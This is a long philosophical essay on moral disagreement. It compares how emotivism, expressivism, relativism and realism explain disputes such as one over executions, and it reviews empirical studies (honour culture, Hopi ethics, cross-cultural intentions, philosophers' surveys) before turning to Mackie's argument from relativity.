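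Other judgements involve facts as well as plans. Anyone who thinks that executions are permissible if they deter murder excludes all combinations of facts and plans in which executions deter murder but the plan forbids them. Paul thinks this and Nora doesn't. They agree about the facts, but no combination is compatible with both Paul's judgements and Nora's. Gibbard can therefore say that their judgements are inconsistent, whereas Ayer could say only that they had different feelings.

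The remaining difficulty concerns the word "not", and Nicholas Unwin pressed it against Gibbard in 2001. Consider three people:

- Ann thinks that lying is wrong.
- Bea does not think that lying is wrong, because she has never considered the question.
- Carl thinks that lying is not wrong.

Ann plans not to lie. Bea and Carl have no such plan, but Carl, unlike Bea, has reached a view. He doesn't plan to lie either, since he may prefer to tell the truth. In the table, his view is that lying is "permitted", so Gibbard must explain what permitting an act in a plan involves beyond not ruling it out. Gibbard's rough answer is that Carl has considered and rejected ruling out lying, which puts him in disagreement with Ann.

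Critics such as Mark Schroeder object that this takes for granted what needed explaining. If one person believes that it is raining and another believes that it isn't, they have the same attitude, belief, towards two claims that cannot both be true. Ann and Carl have different attitudes towards one act, and we need to know why nobody can consistently have both. Gibbard treats disagreement as a basic notion that everyone needs, including people who want to explain belief. He may be right, but his explanation of how moral arguments can be valid then depends on assuming that plans can be inconsistent in the way beliefs are.

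### Quasi-realism

Simon Blackburn, a British expressivist, wanted to show that people who think moral judgements express attitudes can still say nearly everything realists say. He called this project quasi-realism and set it out in *Spreading the Word* (1984) and later books.

Truth is the easiest part to explain. On a deflationary theory of truth, to say "It is true that executions are wrong" is just to say that executions are wrong. So if Nora is entitled to say that executions are wrong, she is also entitled to say that this is true.

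Realists also say that cruelty would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. Blackburn agrees, but he treats this as a moral judgement. When Nora imagines a world where everyone enjoys kicking dogs, she still disapproves of the kicking, because the dogs still suffer. If someone told her that kicking dogs is wrong only because people dislike it, she would think he had a bad moral outlook.

Blackburn explains moral knowledge in terms of improvement. People admire some ways of forming moral attitudes more than others, and may think it better, for instance, to be well informed, impartial and sympathetic. Nora can therefore suspect that one of her verdicts is mistaken, meaning that she might abandon it if she improved in these ways. If she says she knows that torturing children for fun is wrong, she is denying that any real improvement would change her mind. A quasi-realist can also deny that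 Nora knows a verdict she got right by luck. If she accepted it from a wise teacher who had confused two cases, for example, her way of forming the attitude could easily have led her to one that the quasi-realist rejects.

On this account, anyone who says that Nora has moral knowledge is partly endorsing her verdict. Paul can't say she knows that executions are wrong, because he thinks they aren't. This weakness isn't specific to quasi-realism, since Sam can't say that Ruth knows that executions deter murder either.

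Andy Egan raised a more serious objection in 2007. Nora may think that Paul's outlook is so badly wrong that he would keep his verdict after every change he would count as an improvement. She should be able to suspect the same of herself. But if "I am mistaken" means that improvement would change her mind, she can be sure in advance that no mistake of hers would survive all improvement. She has no such assurance about Paul. A quasi-realist can reply that she may also doubt her own idea of what an improvement is. This helps, but she would then have to judge that idea by another of her own standards.

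If Blackburn succeeds, it becomes hard to say how he differs from a realist. *Emotivism and Deflationary Truth* (2002) describes external sceptics, who deny that moral judgements are objectively true without taking any moral position themselves. Blackburn cannot be one of them, because on his reading anyone who denies that kicking dogs is wrong independently of our attitudes is taking a moral position, and a bad one.

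James Dreier suggested in 2004 that realists and quasi-realists differ in how they explain moral thinking. To explain what it is for Nora to think that executions are wrong, a realist will mention wrongness, because he thinks her judgement is about it. A quasi-realist will mention only her attitudes and the role they play in her life. He can also agree with Harman that the wrongness of burning a cat does nothing to explain why a passer-by condemns it, while still holding that burning the cat is wrong and that the passer-by knows this. This is a real difference about what moral judgements are, but it could not help Nora and Paul settle any disagreement between them.

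### Relativism and faultless disagreement

Moore's objection that relativism leaves no real moral disputes applies most clearly to simple subjectivists, who take "Executions are wrong" to mean "I disapprove of executions". Stevenson showed this by translating an argument so that "This is good" becomes "I desire this" and the reply becomes "That isn't so, for I don't". The speakers don't contradict each other, because "I" refers to a different person in each sentence.

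Hare raised the same problem for relativists who take moral judgements to describe a society's standards. In his example, retold in *Meta-ethical Pluralism and Disagreement* (van Gorkum, 2020), a missionary lands on an island of cannibals. The islanders say that killing outsiders for their scalps is good, and the missionary says it is bad. Surely they disagree, even if each side correctly describes its own society's standards.

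Van Gorkum thinks relativists can account for many such disagreements by appealing to the clashing attitudes that the speakers also convey. However, relativists then borrow Stevenson's explanation of the dispute. What the speakers literally say is true or false, but they are not arguing about it.

Some relativists, including Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane, hold instead that Nora and Paul are talking about a single claim, that executions are wrong, which Nora accepts and Paul rejects. On their view, whether the claim is true depends on the standards of whoever assesses it. In a less controversial example, one child says that liquorice is tasty and another says that it isn't. They seem to contradict each other, yet each may be right by his own taste. Philosophers call this "faultless disagreement".

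On this version of relativism, Nora and Paul still contradict each other, but it is harder to see why neither is at fault. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody who assesses the dispute can find both of them right, because no single set of standards makes both verdicts true. By Nora's standards, Paul's belief is false. She can call him faultless only in the sense that he has applied his own standards correctly, and an astrologer who applies the rules of astrology correctly is faultless in the same sense.

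If Nora does regard the disagreement as faultless, it also gives her no reason to reconsider her view. Children who like liquorice needn't wonder whether they are mistaken when they learn that others dislike it. But many people think they should at least reconsider a moral view when someone thoughtful rejects it. Relativists of this kind must either say that these people are confused or explain what Nora could learn from Paul about her own standards.

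### Negotiating the word "wrong"

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggested another possibility in 2013, that people sometimes use a word to argue about how that word should be used. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. One example, originally from Peter Ludlow, concerns Secretariat, an American racehorse that appeared on lists of the century's greatest athletes. Two sports fans might agree about how fast he ran and how he trained, and still argue over whether he was an athlete. Even if they are using "athlete" in different senses and both speak truly, they still disagree about whether horses should be eligible for the honours that athletes get.

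Perhaps Nora and Paul are doing something similar. Suppose Nora uses "wrong" for any act that involves killing a prisoner on purpose, and Paul uses it only for acts that lead to more deaths. They could both be speaking truly. But people also use "wrong" to decide whom to blame and which laws to repeal, so it matters a great deal which use their society adopts. A relativist can then explain why Nora and Paul keep arguing, and can also allow that they might learn from arguing. If they agree on what the word is for, one of them might discover that the other's use serves that purpose better.

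Nora might object that she is talking about executions, not about English. She would say that even if everyone began to use "wrong" in Paul's way, the state still should not kill prisoners. Plunkett and Sundell can answer that people can negotiate about a word without realising it. The sports fans, for example, might also insist that they were talking about the horse.

The greater difficulty is that Nora and Paul would be arguing about how people *should* use the word "wrong". If the answer does not depend on anyone's standards, relativism is not true of every normative question. If the answer varies with their standards, the original problem returns, because Nora and Paul could both be right about how people should use the word. And if "should" expresses an attitude, a non-cognitivist could have explained their dispute without mentioning how people use "wrong".

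### When the facts run out

The views differ most over what happens once Nora and Paul agree on every relevant fact. A realist will say that at least one of them is mistaken if there is a fact about whether executions are wrong. The alternatives are as follows:

| View | What divides Nora and Paul | Is either of them mistaken? | What could still end the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayer's emotivism | Different feelings | No, since neither has made a claim | Showing that one of them is inconsistent, or a change of feeling |
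| Stevenson's emotivism | Attitudes that each wants to change in the other | Not about executions | Persuasion, rational or not |
| Hare's prescriptivism | Conflicting universal prescriptions | Only if one of them cannot accept his or her own prescription from every position | Imagining themselves in those positions and, on Hare's later view, weighing everyone's preferences |
| Gibbard's and Blackburn's expressivism | Inconsistent plans or attitudes | Each can say that the other is | Reflection that changes one of their plans or attitudes |
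| Simple subjectivism | Nothing that they literally say | Not if each reports his or her attitude correctly | They have no contradiction to resolve |
| Assessor relativism | One claim that they assess by different standards | Each is by the other's standards | A change in someone's standards |
| Metalinguistic negotiation | How to use the word "wrong" | Only if one use is better than the other | Agreement on what the word is for |

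Simple subjectivism explains moral disagreement worst, because it leaves Nora and Paul with nothing to argue about. Ayer's view is little better, since it implies that two people who have argued about executions for years have never contradicted each other. It is harder to choose between realism and the expressivism of Gibbard and Blackburn, because on either view Nora can say that Paul is mistaken, that he would be mistaken even if everyone agreed with him, and that she has given him good reasons to change his mind.

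Non-cognitivists must also say which attitude people share when they judge that something is wrong. Björnsson observes in *The significance of ethical disagreement for theories of ethical thought and talk* that the variety of ethical judgements is a problem for non-cognitivists as well as cognitivists. Nora may feel indignant about executions, while another opponent has only a weary sense that they are a mistake. Both judge that executions are wrong, so that judgement cannot consist in either indignation or weariness.

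## How much moral disagreement survives information and reflection?

Nora and Paul are invented, so we can suppose they agree on every relevant fact and have both thought carefully about executions. Real opponents usually disagree about some of the facts, and many have never heard the other side's best arguments. If they had, they might agree. A disagreement is radical if it would survive all the information and good reasoning anyone could supply. Several arguments against moral realism assume that many actual moral disagreements are radical.

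Counting moral disagreements doesn't show how many are radical, meaning that they would survive information and reflection. The World Values Survey has recorded moral beliefs since 1981 and covers more than a hundred countries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Disagreement*, but it records what people think, not what they would think if they knew more. Half of a country might oppose euthanasia only because they overestimate how often relatives pressure the dying into it. Their disagreement with the other half would not be radical, even if it was bitter. Agreement can also mislead, because two people who both say that lying is wrong might disagree if they considered the hard cases.

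### Explaining a dispute away

Realists have several explanations, which philosophers call defusing explanations, for why people disagree about moral facts they could in principle discover. The most familiar is that people have different factual beliefs, as Ruth and Sam do. In *Furman v. Georgia*, Justice Thurgood Marshall predicted that most Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar tested this in 1976 by giving adults in Amherst, Massachusetts, essays on the subject. Support fell among those who read about the death penalty's effects, but people who wanted retribution were less likely to change their minds.

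Two societies can also reach different verdicts by applying the same principle in different circumstances. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, gives the example of infanticide. A society that may starve in a bad winter might allow it while a rich country forbids it, though both believe that killing is permissible only in extreme circumstances. If so, they don't really disagree, because each would accept the other's verdict in the other's situation.

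Self-interest makes people resist moral views that condemn what they want to do. A slaveholder, for example, had a lot to lose by concluding that slavery was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may be why people disagree more in ethics than in subjects where they have less at stake.

Bias can affect even people who look at the evidence. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two studies of capital punishment, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Half supported capital punishment and half opposed it. Each group found the study on its own side more convincing and reported that its original view had grown stronger.

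People may also have reflected too little. Derek Parfit thought this could be true even of philosophers as a group, because religion constrained moral inquiry for most of history and secular ethics is still young.

Realists don't have to explain away every dispute. As Fitzpatrick points out, they can allow that some moral questions are too hard for us and that others have no definite answer, perhaps because the word "person" has no sharp boundary. But they need evidence for the explanations they give. The mere fact that an opponent disagrees is a poor reason to believe that he is biased or hasn't thought enough.

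### Hopi ethics

In the 1940s, the American philosopher Richard Brandt interviewed Hopi people in Arizona, looking for moral disagreements that did not depend on different factual beliefs. He reported in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) that Hopi children sometimes tied a bird to a string and played with it so roughly that it soon died, and that the adults saw nothing wrong with this. Brandt tried to find a factual belief that would explain why they were less troubled than most white Americans would have been, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or that animals are rewarded after death. He found none, and concluded that the two groups had different basic moral attitudes.

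Michele Moody-Adams objected in 1997 that an outsider can hardly establish this. What an act means to the people who perform it may depend on much more than a few factual beliefs that an interviewer can check one at a time, so Brandt could not be sure that he and the Hopi were judging the same act. Brandt also compared opinions that people already held. White Americans who condemned the children's game mostly accepted hunting and slaughterhouses, and either group might have changed its view if pressed to be consistent.

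### Honour and insult in the American South

Philosophers have discussed another case much more. In *Culture of Honor* (1996), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that white men in the American South are readier than Northerners to answer an insult with violence. Many white settlers in the South came from herding families, for example in Scotland. Cattle are easy to steal, so a herder benefited from a reputation for fierce retaliation. On this account, the attitude persisted after the herding ended.

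Cohen, Nisbett and two colleagues tested how male students from the American South and North at the University of Michigan reacted to an insult. As a student walked down a corridor, a man working for the experimenters bumped into him and called him an "asshole". Students in a control group walked past without incident. In one experiment, cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, rose by 79 percent in insulted Southerners and by 42 percent in Southerners in the control group. In Northerners it rose by 33 percent after an insult and 39 percent without one. In another experiment, the student next met a large man coming towards him in a narrow passage. Southerners in the control group stepped aside when the man was about nine feet away, but insulted Southerners waited until he was about three feet away. Northerners stepped aside at about six feet whether or not they had been insulted.

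Nisbett and Cohen also asked people about violence. Fitzpatrick reports that white Southerners were more likely than white Northerners to call it "extremely justified" for a man to respond violently to an insult, and to disapprove of a man who didn't. They also sent employers letters from a fictitious job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, he had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and in the other, he had stolen a car when his family desperately needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated them alike.

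The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argue that the disagreement over violence would probably persist in ideal conditions. Northerners and Southerners seem to agree on what counts as an insult, neither group seems irrational, and it is hard to see how Southerners profit from being quick to fight. Doris and Plakias also cite an unpublished study of Chinese and American students. The students read about a town where rioters will kill many people unless the authorities punish somebody for a murder, so the authorities frame an innocent man. The Americans tended to say that this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment. But the two groups did not differ significantly on factual questions, such as whether the framed man would suffer.

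These studies may not have found moral disagreements at all. A rise in cortisol may show that a man is angry, but not that he thinks violence is right. The surveys and letters are closer to evidence of moral judgements, but Brian Leiter, like Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, questions whether Southerners think more violence is permissible or are only more willing to forgive it. The Chinese students' view of the townspeople suggests that the students also cared about the innocent man's liberty, but differed from the Americans over how to weigh it against peace. Fitzpatrick also complains that Doris and his colleagues discuss only research that finds disagreement, and not work such as John Mikhail's, which found striking similarities between cultures in judgements about battery.

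Fitzpatrick mainly objects that none of these people seem to have reflected enough. Psychologists increasingly think that most moral verdicts are quick, automatic responses, and people pick up many of the norms behind them from their communities. Many people condemn consensual incest between siblings, for instance, but cannot say why. Realists often hold that we learn moral facts by a more demanding method, reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our verdicts about cases, our principles and our background beliefs until they cohere. If Northerners and Southerners had done this, they might have come to agree.

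*The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) says that reflection probably would not bring Southerners and Northerners to agree. People using this method try to make their views coherent, and two people who start from different verdicts could each end up with a different coherent view. The dissertation adds that if the method brings agreement only in idealised conditions, realists have not explained how actual people can learn moral facts. These arguments give good reason to doubt that reflection would end the dispute, but they are not evidence that it would continue, and nobody has asked a group of Southerners and Northerners to try the method.

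Even a deep difference over honour might not count against moral realism. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* rejects the theory that honour norms exist to deter thieves and argues that they regulate competition for prestige. If so, honour norms differ from liberal norms even more than Doris and Plakias suppose. But the article also argues that the lasting appeal of honour norms and their plausibility in some contexts support pluralism, which allows that honour and liberal values could both be genuine.

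### Intentions in ten societies

Most Western readers would think it obvious that taking someone's bag on purpose is worse than taking it by mistake. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people everywhere think so by interviewing 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners. The other two, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa, were Western.

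Each participant heard four stories in which someone hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the person acted on purpose or had a motive. In others the act was an accident, or the person had a reason not to do it. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment or reward, and what other people would think of him.

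Across all ten societies, the odds of a verdict one point harsher were about five times as high when there was an intention or motive. They were 20 times as high for theft, but only about 1.5 times as high for the food taboo. The effect was strongest in the two Western groups and was not statistically significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Cognition and Culture), Dan Sperber doubts that the ratings can be compared in this way. Ideas such as "bad person" and "punishment" may differ too much between cultures. The Yasawans gave almost the same mild rating to everything, including poisoning a well, and Sperber suspects they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft story also involved strangers, whereas Yasawans nearly all know one another, and many find it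 more acceptable to steal from an expensive tourist resort than from a fellow villager.

In his reply to Sperber, Clark Barrett accepted that differences in interpretation might explain some or even all of the variation, but he defended the study as a careful measurement that later work could explain. This seems fair, but the study therefore cannot yet show that the Yasawans disagree with anyone about whether intentions matter. Barrett and colleagues mention another possible explanation. Researchers have reported that some Pacific societies discourage people from speculating about others' reasons. Someone who follows this rule might ignore a thief's intentions because discussing them is rude, and still think intentions matter morally.

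### Disagreement among philosophers

Leiter thinks philosophers provide better evidence of radical disagreement than any of these groups, because they have spent years reflecting on moral questions and know one another's arguments. The largest recent source on philosophers' views is the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. It went to 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Some chose more than one answer, and others gave answers that the table omits.

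| Question | Most common answer | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Which theory of right and wrong is correct? | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |
| Should one divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person and not five? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
| Should one push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley from killing five? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |
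| Is abortion in the first three months normally permissible? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% |
| Is it normally permissible to eat meat? | Yes, 48% | No, but other animal products are permissible, 27%; neither is permissible, 18% |

Virtue ethics starts from good character, consequentialism judges acts by their results, and deontology holds that some duties bind us even when breaking them would have better results. Philosophers are split almost evenly between these theories, but most agree on capital punishment and early abortion.

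Two later surveys, whose results *ethics data* presents in charts, found much the same among ethicists. The first recruited 364 philosophers through popular philosophy websites, and most of them worked in ethics. The second invited 136 ethicists at 28 randomly chosen American universities and colleges, of whom 48 took part. Respondents again disagreed about moral theory, and also about what justifies punishment. Yet in the first survey, 85 percent of those who worked on punishment thought the death penalty should be illegal. Among respondents with an opinion, 91 percent thought abortion should be legal in the first three months, but only 51 percent thought so for the last three. One position had a clear majority on most of the roughly one hundred issues in the surveys.

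These majorities may partly reflect shared politics, because liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one. In the first survey, 47 percent of conservatives wanted the death penalty to be illegal, but none of the few conservatives in the second survey did. Shared politics can't be the whole explanation, though, since respondents still disagreed about moral theory and the purpose of punishment.

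We also don't know whether the remaining disagreements are radical. Years of further thought seem to have changed little. Among philosophers who took both the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points overall. But philosophers are far from ideal judges, even on cases they know well.

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) found that the order in which philosophers read moral puzzles affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman then gave expertise a better chance to make a difference in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, which compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two stories about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people.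 In one, somebody diverts it onto a track where it kills one person. In the other, somebody stops it by pushing a man in front of it or dropping him through a trapdoor.

Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26 percent rated the two acts as morally equal if they read about the diversion first, and 56 percent if they read about it second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42 and 52 percent, though the larger effect among ethicists may be due to chance. Half of all participants were told to think about how they would judge other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order affected them just as much.

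Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between two plans for a disaster, one with a certain outcome and the other a gamble. When the descriptions gave the number of people who would die, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble. Only 32 percent did so when equivalent descriptions gave the number who would be saved.

According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that the order of cases affects philosophers' judgments. If order can change a specialist's verdict, some disagreements between specialists may have equally trivial causes, and so may some of their agreement. This weakens Leiter's case. However, although Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first experiment found signs that order changed which general principles philosophers accepted, their later one found none. Fifteen seconds is also not much time to reflect, and the order of two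 stories can hardly explain why consequentialists and deontologists have been arguing for so long.

### Moving towards agreement

Some moral disagreements do end. Aristotle defended slavery, and it was legal in much of the world until the nineteenth century. People still enslave others today, but hardly anyone defends slavery in public. Every ethicist in the second survey thought that chattel slavery and killing people for their religious beliefs were immoral.

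The change in opinion about slavery doesn't by itself show that humanity discovered a moral truth. The Union won the American Civil War, and the British navy suppressed much of the Atlantic slave trade. Fitzpatrick notes that one culture's dominance over others can reduce moral diversity without bringing anyone closer to the truth. But many defenders of slavery held false beliefs about the people they enslaved, ignored what those people told them, and profited from doing so. To the extent that opinion changed because people gave up those beliefs and listened to former slaves such as Frederick Douglass, the change looks like progress. Realists will describe it as progress towards a truth that already existed. Expressivists such as Blackburn can call it an improvement in people's attitudes, so the change doesn't favour either view.

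Experiments can test the effects of discussion more directly. In September 2019, James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and their colleagues brought 523 registered American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. The voters received briefing papers with arguments on both sides, discussed immigration, health care and other issues in small moderated groups, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. The share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from about four in five to about two in five. Democrats became much less supportive of some expensive proposals, including a government bond for every newborn. The views of a control group that did not attend changed much less.

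Much of the original disagreement therefore depended on what the voters had not yet heard or considered. But this doesn't show that they moved towards the truth, since nobody had an independent measure of which immigration policy was right. People who spend a weekend with strangers may become more moderate because they want to get on, and moderation isn't always an improvement. If abolitionists and slaveholders had met and settled on a milder form of slavery, the abolitionists would have moved away from the truth.

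The evidence of progress would be stronger if the people who learned the most also changed their views the most, and if separate groups that began with opposite majorities ended up agreeing. Even then, the view they came to share might be mistaken.

### What a decisive study would need

To find out whether a real dispute over executions was radical, researchers would have to make sure that both sides understood the question in the same way. Brandt's interviews and the ratings from Yasawa are open to doubt on this point. Both sides would also need the same true beliefs about deterrence, wrongful convictions and anything else that affected their verdicts, even if the researchers had not thought to ask about it. Neither side could have anything to gain from its answer. The researchers would have to vary the order and wording of the questions to see which verdicts were stable. They would also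 have to give people enough time, perhaps years, to work through the best arguments on both sides without pressure to conform.

None of the studies so far comes close to testing how much people still disagree when they share the same factual beliefs and have enough time to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman varied the order and wording of their scenarios but gave participants very little time. Fishkin and Diamond allowed several days but did not try to make everyone's factual beliefs the same.

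A bigger budget would solve only part of the problem, because researchers would also need to know what counts as a source of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that philosophers have no agreed list. Some think that emotion distorts moral judgement, while others think that people need it to judge well. Suppose Nora's opposition to executions rests partly on horror at the thought of one. A researcher who treats horror as a bias might correct for it and find that she then agrees with Paul. Another researcher might treat it as insight and find that their disagreement is radical.

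The standard for reflection is just as unclear. Fitzpatrick notes that if realists make the ideal conditions too demanding, no human could meet them, but if they make them too easy, disagreement will obviously persist. Descriptions of reflective equilibrium are also too vague to determine whether a particular person has reached it. Unless realists specify in advance how much reflection is enough, they can respond to any disagreement that remains after a study by saying that the participants needed to reflect longer.

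## If a dispute cannot be settled, does it have a right answer?

Plenty of ordinary questions have answers that nobody can find. The number of people in Rome when Julius Caesar died was either odd or even, but no record or ruin will ever show which. Suppose that researchers could somehow run a decisive study, and that Nora and Paul still disagreed about executions afterward. Many people would conclude that neither of them is right, because a question that nobody could ever answer is not a real question. Anyone who draws that conclusion has to explain how moral questions that nobody can settle differ from the question about Rome.

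### The verification principle

A. J. Ayer told them apart using the verification principle, on which he based his emotivism. It holds that a meaningful claim must be either true by definition or testable by experience. The claim about Rome passes because somebody at the time could have counted. "Executions are wrong even if they deter murder" seems to fail because Nora and Paul expect to observe the same things whichever of them is right. By this principle, the sentence is neither true nor false, so neither Nora nor Paul can have the right answer.

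The well-known objection is that the principle fails its own test. No experience counts for or against it, and it doesn't seem to be true by definition, since people apparently understand many claims they have no idea how to test. So if it were true, it would be meaningless, and a meaningless sentence can't be true. Ayer replied in 1946 that he meant the principle as a definition of "meaning", though not an arbitrary one. But Nora can then accept that her claim has no meaning in Ayer's sense and still ask whether it is true. Ayer would have to show that nothing can be true unless it has his kind of meaning, which realists deny.

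Few philosophers still defend the principle, but many people find a related thought convincing. Physicists who disagree about a theory usually agree on which experiment would decide between them, while people who disagree about ethics seem to have no method for settling it. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, distinguishes four things that having no method could mean. If it means that people have no idea how to proceed, the claim is false, because they draw analogies, look for inconsistencies and imagine themselves in each other's place. If it means that none of these methods is justified, the claim needs an argument that doesn't already assume that there are no moral facts. If it means that no method is guaranteed to convince everyone, Enoch agrees, but points out that people can resist a good method because they are foolish, stubborn or have something to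 lose. If it means that people don't agree on a method, the same is true of creationists and biologists, who can still be arguing about a matter of fact. Disagreement about method is also itself a disagreement, so it can count against moral realism only if disagreement in general does.

### Convergence and cognitive shortcomings

The British philosopher David Wiggins suggested a milder condition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." This means that people in a good position to judge would come to agree on a true claim. Wiggins added that the best explanation of their agreement must depend on X being true, so a government could not make a belief true by brainwashing everyone into it.

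On this view, ordinary moral disagreement doesn't threaten moral truth, because it mostly occurs in poor conditions. But if Nora and Paul's disagreement is radical, people would not converge on either verdict even in good conditions, so it is neither true that executions are wrong nor true that they are permissible. Other moral claims, such as that it is wrong to torture children for fun, could still be true.

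If favourable circumstances include having excellent moral judgement, every moral truth meets the condition trivially, because people who judged perfectly would all accept it. If they include only non-moral information and good logic, realists can ask why those should be enough for people to recognise moral truths. People who knew every fact outside chemistry and reasoned flawlessly might still disagree about chemistry, but nobody would conclude from this that there are no facts about chemistry.

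In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), Crispin Wright proposed another condition, cognitive command. An area of thought meets it if we can know in advance that any disagreement within it involves a cognitive shortcoming, such as missing evidence or a slip in reasoning. He made exceptions for disagreements due to vagueness or to differences in how much evidence people demand. The idea is that people who form beliefs about independent facts are a little like cameras. If two cameras pointed at the same scene produce different pictures, at least one is faulty or badly placed. Humour seems not to meet the condition, because two people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without either having missed anything.

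Wright thought that claims in areas that fail the condition could still be true in a less demanding sense, by meeting the standards that people use when they discuss such things. If ethics fails the condition, it may still be true that executions are wrong, but this truth would be more like that of "this joke is funny" than that of "this particle is a proton".

It is hard to tell whether ethics meets Wright's condition. Enoch imagines two clever, careful people who do the same long calculation and get different results. Even if nobody can find a mistake, we conclude that one of them made one, because we already believe that the calculation has only one correct result. A realist can likewise infer that at least one of Nora and Paul has a shortcoming, without being able to say what it is. Someone who insists that neither has a shortcoming is assuming that there was no fact to miss.

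This shows that realists can consistently keep their view, but it gives nobody else much reason to adopt it. We are confident that Joan or John made a slip partly because people who compare calculations nearly always find one. Nora and Paul have compared their reasoning for years without finding anything similar. Enoch accepts that the apparent lack of a shortcoming should carry some weight with someone undecided about realism.

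### Mackie's argument from relativity

J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that all positive moral judgements are false, a view known as error theory. He thought that when people call an act wrong, they mean that it has an objective property that gives everyone a reason not to do it, whatever they want. He argued that nothing has such a property. His argument does not assume that there is a way to settle every real question.

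Mackie gave two arguments that there are no objective values. One was that such values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and that people would need a special faculty to detect them. The other, the argument from relativity, starts from the differences between moral codes. Mackie knew that these differences prove nothing by themselves. Many ancient Greeks thought slavery permissible and we do not, but there may still be a truth about slavery that people haven't always accepted.

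Mackie argued that scientists disagree because they have too little evidence and have to speculate, whereas moral codes differ because they "reflect ways of life". For example, he said people approve of monogamy because they live in a monogamous society, rather than living monogamously because they approve of it. He thought this explained moral differences better than the idea that everyone perceives objective values but most people perceive them very badly.

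However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mackie's explanation, though it doesn't mention moral facts, is compatible with them. A woman might approve of monogamy only because she grew up with it, and monogamy might still be better than the alternatives. Similarly, most medieval Europeans believed that the sun goes round the earth because their teachers said so, but there was still a fact about whether it does.

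It could still weaken the case for them. Some realists take the modern agreement that slavery is wrong as a sign that people gradually discover moral truths. If changes in how people live explain this agreement as well, it is no longer evidence for realism. But there is a difference between losing a reason to believe in moral facts and having a reason to deny them. To turn disagreement into a direct argument against moral facts, we need a premise about people's access to them:

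1. If there are moral facts, people in favourable conditions can discover them.
2. If people in favourable conditions could discover them, those people would largely agree about morality.
3. People disagree a great deal about morality even in favourable conditions.
4. Therefore, there are no moral facts.

A realist can avoid the conclusion by rejecting the first premise, but few want to. Russ Shafer-Landau, himself a realist, describes the result as "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal". If nobody could ever discover the moral facts, they would not help anyone decide how to live.

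Richard Rowland has defended a version of the first premise, as Sampson explains in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*. Rowland argues that a moral fact must make a difference to how some possible person ought to act, and that a fact no possible person could discover would make no such difference. This is doubtful. Suppose the standard drug will kill a patient because he has an allergy his doctor cannot detect. Given what she knows, she ought to prescribe it, but in another sense she ought not to, because it will kill him. Enoch allows that what people ought to do given what they know may always be knowable, but sees no reason to think that every moral truth is knowable. Rowland could answer that a better-equipped doctor would have found the allergy. But if a fact can affect what this doctor ought to do even though she can't discover it, it is unclear why it should matter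 that someone else could.

Realists more often accept a modest version of the first premise, that people in good conditions can discover some moral facts. They can then say that people agree about many of these facts, such as that pain is bad, and that most other disagreement occurs in poor conditions.

Enoch thinks self-interest explains much moral disagreement. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that people in rich countries ought to give nearly all their money to famine relief. If they are right, self-interest can explain why hardly anyone believes them, since anyone who did would have to give up almost everything or think of herself as a terrible person. Enoch also notes that it would have been very surprising if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it. Self-interest can even explain the pattern that impressed Mackie, because people who have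 built their lives around a practice have a strong motive to approve of it.

This explanation works less well for disputes in which neither side has much to gain. Neither Nora nor Paul expects to be executed, and people don't gain financially from preferring one theory of population ethics to another. Enoch says only that interests explain a lot of disagreement, not all of it. He concludes that Mackie's argument has some force but not much, because the best explanation depends partly on how likely we thought moral facts were to begin with. That seems right, but it also means that people who already doubted realism can reasonably prefer Mackie's explanation.

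### An undecidable question in mathematics

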